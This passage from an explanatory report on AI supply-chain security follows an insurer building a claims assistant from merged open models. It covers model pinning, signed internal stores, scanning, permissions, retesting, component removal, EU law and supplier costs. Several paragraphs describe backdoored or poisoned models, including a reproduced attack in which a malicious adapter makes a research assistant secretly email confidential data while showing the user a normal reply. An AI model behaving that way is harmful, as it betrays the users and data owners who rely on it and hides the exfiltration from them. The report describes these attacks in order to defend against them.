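Pinning means specifying the exact version of a component instead of requesting it by name. It stops swaps like the one in November, when an attacker replaced harmless chat templates with harmful ones. A label such as "latest" doesn't prevent this, because the publisher can attach it to a different file at any time.

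A pinned version can still disappear if its owner deletes it. The insurer therefore needs an internal store with a copy of every approved file, and its servers should load models only from there. New downloads go to a separate machine first and enter the store after they pass the insurer's checks.

The store is also a good target for attackers, since one change to it could affect every application in the business. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that badly set permissions or missing signatures could let an insider alter a model's weights unnoticed. Few people should be able to add files, and the insurer should sign each approved file with its own key. The store should also keep a log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace.

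Because a pinned component doesn't update itself, the insurer has to look for security fixes and decide which ones to accept.

### What a scan can find

File scanners look for known malware and for instructions that can start other programs. They are quick and cheap, and they catch careless attackers. The Australian guidance cites 2025 research in which security checks on popular sharing sites failed to flag malicious model files uploaded there. The 2026 campaigns on Hugging Face used ordinary Python code and chat templates, which many scanners did not flag.

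The insurer can add simple checks of its own. It can refuse pickle files and custom code, which removes the most direct ways of running a program during loading. A chat template is short, so an engineer can compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. A program can compare a GGUF file's length with the space its weights need and flag anything left over. However, none of these checks can show what the weights have learned.

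### Limiting what each component can reach

The merging tool opens files from several strangers at once, so the engineer should run it on an isolated machine with no access keys, customer records or internet connection.

In the finished application, each component should run under its own account with only the permissions its job requires. None of the claims assistant's four running models needs internet access, the insurer's cloud keys or permission to send letters. The form reader needs to read the current form and pass on its text, but it doesn't need access to the archive of past claims.

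The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests recording which operations a model's software performs during testing and raising an alarm if it later does something new. If the form reader tried to open a network connection, for example, the business would have good reason to stop it. This method is better at detecting hostile code than at detecting a backdoor, because a form reader that inflates a sum performs the same operations as one that copies it correctly.

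Blocking the internet is not enough if the application gives a model a way to send data out. Red Hat, a software company that sells tools for running models, reproduced an attack in which an adapter in the safetensors format made a research assistant email confidential drug data to an outside address. The user saw a normal reply. The assistant still sent ordinary emails to colleagues correctly, so a test of its usual work would probably have missed the problem.

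Red Hat used a mock email tool that sent nothing. In a real application, the message would have left through the company's own mail system. A firewall around the model would not have stopped it, but a mail tool that accepts only approved recipients would have. If the insurer ever lets its assistant send letters, it should set such a limit in the mail tool, where the model's output cannot change it.

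Red Hat also warns about a setting in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The setting lets anyone who can send requests to the program's control functions add an adapter while the model is running, use it and remove it. It is off by default and is labelled in vLLM's code as for local development only, but businesses sometimes copy it from a test system into a live one. An adapter loaded this way would not appear in the insurer's bill of materials. The insurer can avoid this by loading approved adapters only at startup and restricting which programs may contact the server.

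### Testing again after a change

Under the Australian guidance, organisations should verify and test each new version of a model before using it. In an application that combines models, a change to one component can alter another's input, so the insurer has to test the whole assistant as well as the changed part. A new tokenizer, chat template, loading library or compression setting counts as a change even if the weights stay the same.

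The insurer can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past claims and have someone read only the letters that differ in substance. It should keep hashes of the test claims and their expected results, because an attacker who could edit either could make a bad version pass. It also needs to add tests when researchers describe new attacks, since a test set from 2025 would contain no poisoned chat templates.

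### Removing a component

The insurer can remove a separate model by switching it off, but something has to take over its job. If the moderation model is switched off, staff might check every draft more carefully until a replacement is ready. The embedding model is harder to replace because lists of numbers from different models can't be compared, so the insurer would have to convert its entire archive again. Converting a million passages at 200 a second would take about 83 minutes.

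A merged model has no separate part to switch off. In the opening example, the merge of models A and B has the weights (1.2, 1.5). To remove B, the insurer needs B's task vector, (0, −1.0), and its coefficient, 0.5. Subtracting half of −1.0 from the second weight gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, so the model without B is (1.2, 2.0). The insurer can't work out the task vector or the coefficient from the merged weights alone.

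Even with both figures, subtraction works only if the engineer merged the models by plain addition. TIES keeps only the changes in the dominant direction for each weight. Suppose three models change one weight by +0.2, +0.3 and −0.6. The negative change is larger than the two positive ones together, so TIES keeps −0.6 and discards the others. Subtracting −0.6 to remove the third model returns the weight to the base model's value but doesn't restore the two discarded changes. A new merge of the two remaining models would change the weight by +0.25, the average of their changes.

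Rounding the merged weights or training the model further causes similar problems. The reliable method is to rebuild the merge from the stored files without the unwanted model, which requires the recorded recipe. If the flaw is in the base model, the recipe isn't enough. The insurer would also have to replace its three additions, because they consist of changes to that particular base.

The insurer can prepare for the easier cases by building, testing and storing three spare merges, each leaving out one of the additions. Each spare is about 15 GB, so together they take up about 45 GB. If researchers announce a flaw in the summarising model, the insurer can switch within minutes to the spare that leaves it out. It will already know from its tests how much worse the summaries will be.

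The insurer can test the plan in a rehearsal, in which the team removes one component and the insurer measures how long this takes and whether staff can still answer claims. The team should also practise finding the letters that the removed version drafted, which is possible only if the assistant stores the model's version number with every draft.

### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance in October 2025 with agencies from seven other countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, and updated it in March 2026. The centre asks organisations to keep a bill of materials for AI and ordinary software, a register of approved model versions, and a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain. It also recommends safe file formats, minimal permissions and contracts that state who is responsible for what.

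The guidance lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt malicious changes in a model before use, though it presents them as reducing only some attacks. In the SMOKE experiments, fine-tuning and compression made a poisoned model more dangerous. A business merging models should therefore test a model again after using any of these methods on it.

The Coalition for Secure AI focuses more on the steps between download and release. It wants developers to sign each saved version of a model and verify it before the next stage of training, and to document every pre-trained part and its dependencies. For the insurer, this would mean checking the hashes of all four inputs just before the merge, in case someone had altered a file in storage.

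Governments have moved towards a common format for the records. Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces US support to 2023, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said software bills of materials should include AI models and their data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI systems in seven groups, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security. The elements are voluntary, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that they add to the ordinary software bill of materials instead of replacing it.

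The G7 list covers most of what the insurer's entry contains, such as names, versions, hashes, licences and earlier models. But its examples of lineage are models that developers used for fine-tuning or distillation, and it has no separate element for merging coefficients or the merging tool. A merged model's G7 record could therefore be complete and still lack the information needed to rebuild the model.

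The working group also considered an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may handle this through other rules. This is a significant gap, because a business comparing two suppliers' records would not find a heading for what each system is allowed to do. The group warns that a bill of materials is not enough unless an organisation connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

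CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner agencies, followed two months later. It covers all software, including AI, and creates no new legal requirements. Its new elements include hashes, licences and the SBOM author's signature. Every software version should have a new SBOM, and SBOM authors should state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

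That last rule is particularly useful for models. CISA wants readers to be able to rule out a newly reported flaw if the flawed component isn't on the list. The insurer can't do this for its summarising model, whose parent was deleted, but an entry marked "unknown" at least shows readers that they can't. CISA also allows the list to omit files that aren't code. The insurer shouldn't use that exception for its chat template or tokenizer, since either can carry an attack.

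### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it may not apply to the claims assistant. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's July guidance, says the Act covers software that a business supplies to users to run themselves, but usually not software that users only reach online. The Act therefore probably doesn't apply to an insurer that builds an assistant for its own staff, or to one that offers it to other insurers purely as an online service.

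If the insurer sold the assistant in the EU as software to install, the insurer would count as its manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, even though strangers made most of the models. The Act could also cover a model on the insurer's own servers if an app that customers install couldn't do its job without that model. Most duties begin on 11 December 2027, but according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

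The European Union (2024) requires manufacturers to exercise "due diligence" over third-party components so that these don't compromise the product's security. Orrick says a manufacturer doesn't become responsible for making each open-source component comply with the Act, but the finished product that contains them must comply. A person who shares a model for free generally isn't placing it on the market, so the insurer can't assume that anyone earlier in the supply chain has done the compliance work.

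Manufacturers also have to assess risks against the Act's requirements rather than the level of risk they are willing to accept. They have to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation and normally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. Public models can disappear within months, so the internal store of files would be nearly essential. Manufacturers also have to review whether new threats require new tests, so repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough.

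The European Union also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product already on the market, and then supplies it, as a manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties. According to Orrick, an update counts as a substantial modification if it alters the product's purpose, significantly changes its security risk or affects its compliance. Merging a stranger's weights into a product could well meet that test. If the change affects the security of only part of the product, the duties cover only that part.

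Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a manufacturer must report a flaw in an outside component to the authorities only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must still deal with other flaws and tell whoever maintains the component, but there may be nobody to tell if the component is a deleted model whose owner is unknown.

The AI Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Under Article 25, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. These duties have not yet taken effect. High-risk uses include assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Drafting replies to claims is probably not high-risk, but the insurer could become a provider if it adapted the assistant to set health premiums. The Commission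 may later explain how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act and with DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which covers insurers.

### Costs, and the choice of a single supplier

These records take little time to make. Calculating the hash of a 15 GB model takes about half a minute at 500 MB a second, and documenting a merge might take an hour. Without a record of the merge, the insurer may be unable to rebuild its language model.

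Testing takes far more time. Suppose each of the seven components changes six times a year, and testing the whole assistant takes two working days. Testing after every change would take 84 days a year. If the insurer accepted updates only once a quarter, testing would take eight days a year, but a security fix would wait more than six weeks on average. A sensible compromise is to group ordinary updates and test urgent fixes as they arrive.

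Isolation takes engineering time, but it can save the most money. In the earlier example of seven components with broad permissions, separating them would cut the expected loss by about £57,000, to £10,600.

Using fewer components reduces both the risk of compromise and the work of managing it. If the insurer used the base model without its three additions, it would have four outside components instead of seven. The chance of at least one compromise would fall from 6.8% to 3.9%, and there would be no merge to record or rebuild. The assistant would probably answer insurance questions less accurately and write worse summaries, unless the insurer trained its own replacement on past claims.

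The insurer could also buy the whole assistant from one accountable supplier, which would be under contract and probably have a better security team than its own. But it would no longer be able to see the individual models. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre say such services make adoption simpler but create blind spots.

Suppose a compromise of the supplier would cost the insurer the full £1 million. The supplier would then be safer than seven components with broad permissions if its risk of compromise was below 6.8%, which a good supplier could well achieve. To be safer than seven well-isolated components, its risk would have to be below 1.06%. Its entire service, which may itself include several models, would then have to be about as safe as one ordinary component.

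A contract can recover some of the control that the insurer gives up. The Australian guidance suggests audit rights, limits on using customers' data for training, and continuity of service requirements. The insurer could also require the supplier to announce every model change and report flaws within a fixed time. Writing these duties into the contract matters more for an online service, because the Cyber Resilience Act usually won't impose them on the supplier.

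The insurer also needs to be able to switch suppliers. In the survey by Plexal and the Oxford centre, 28% of participants, or about five people, reported that their organisation had changed suppliers over trust or compliance. If the insurer keeps its own test claims, policy clauses and past letters, it can try out a replacement before it needs one.
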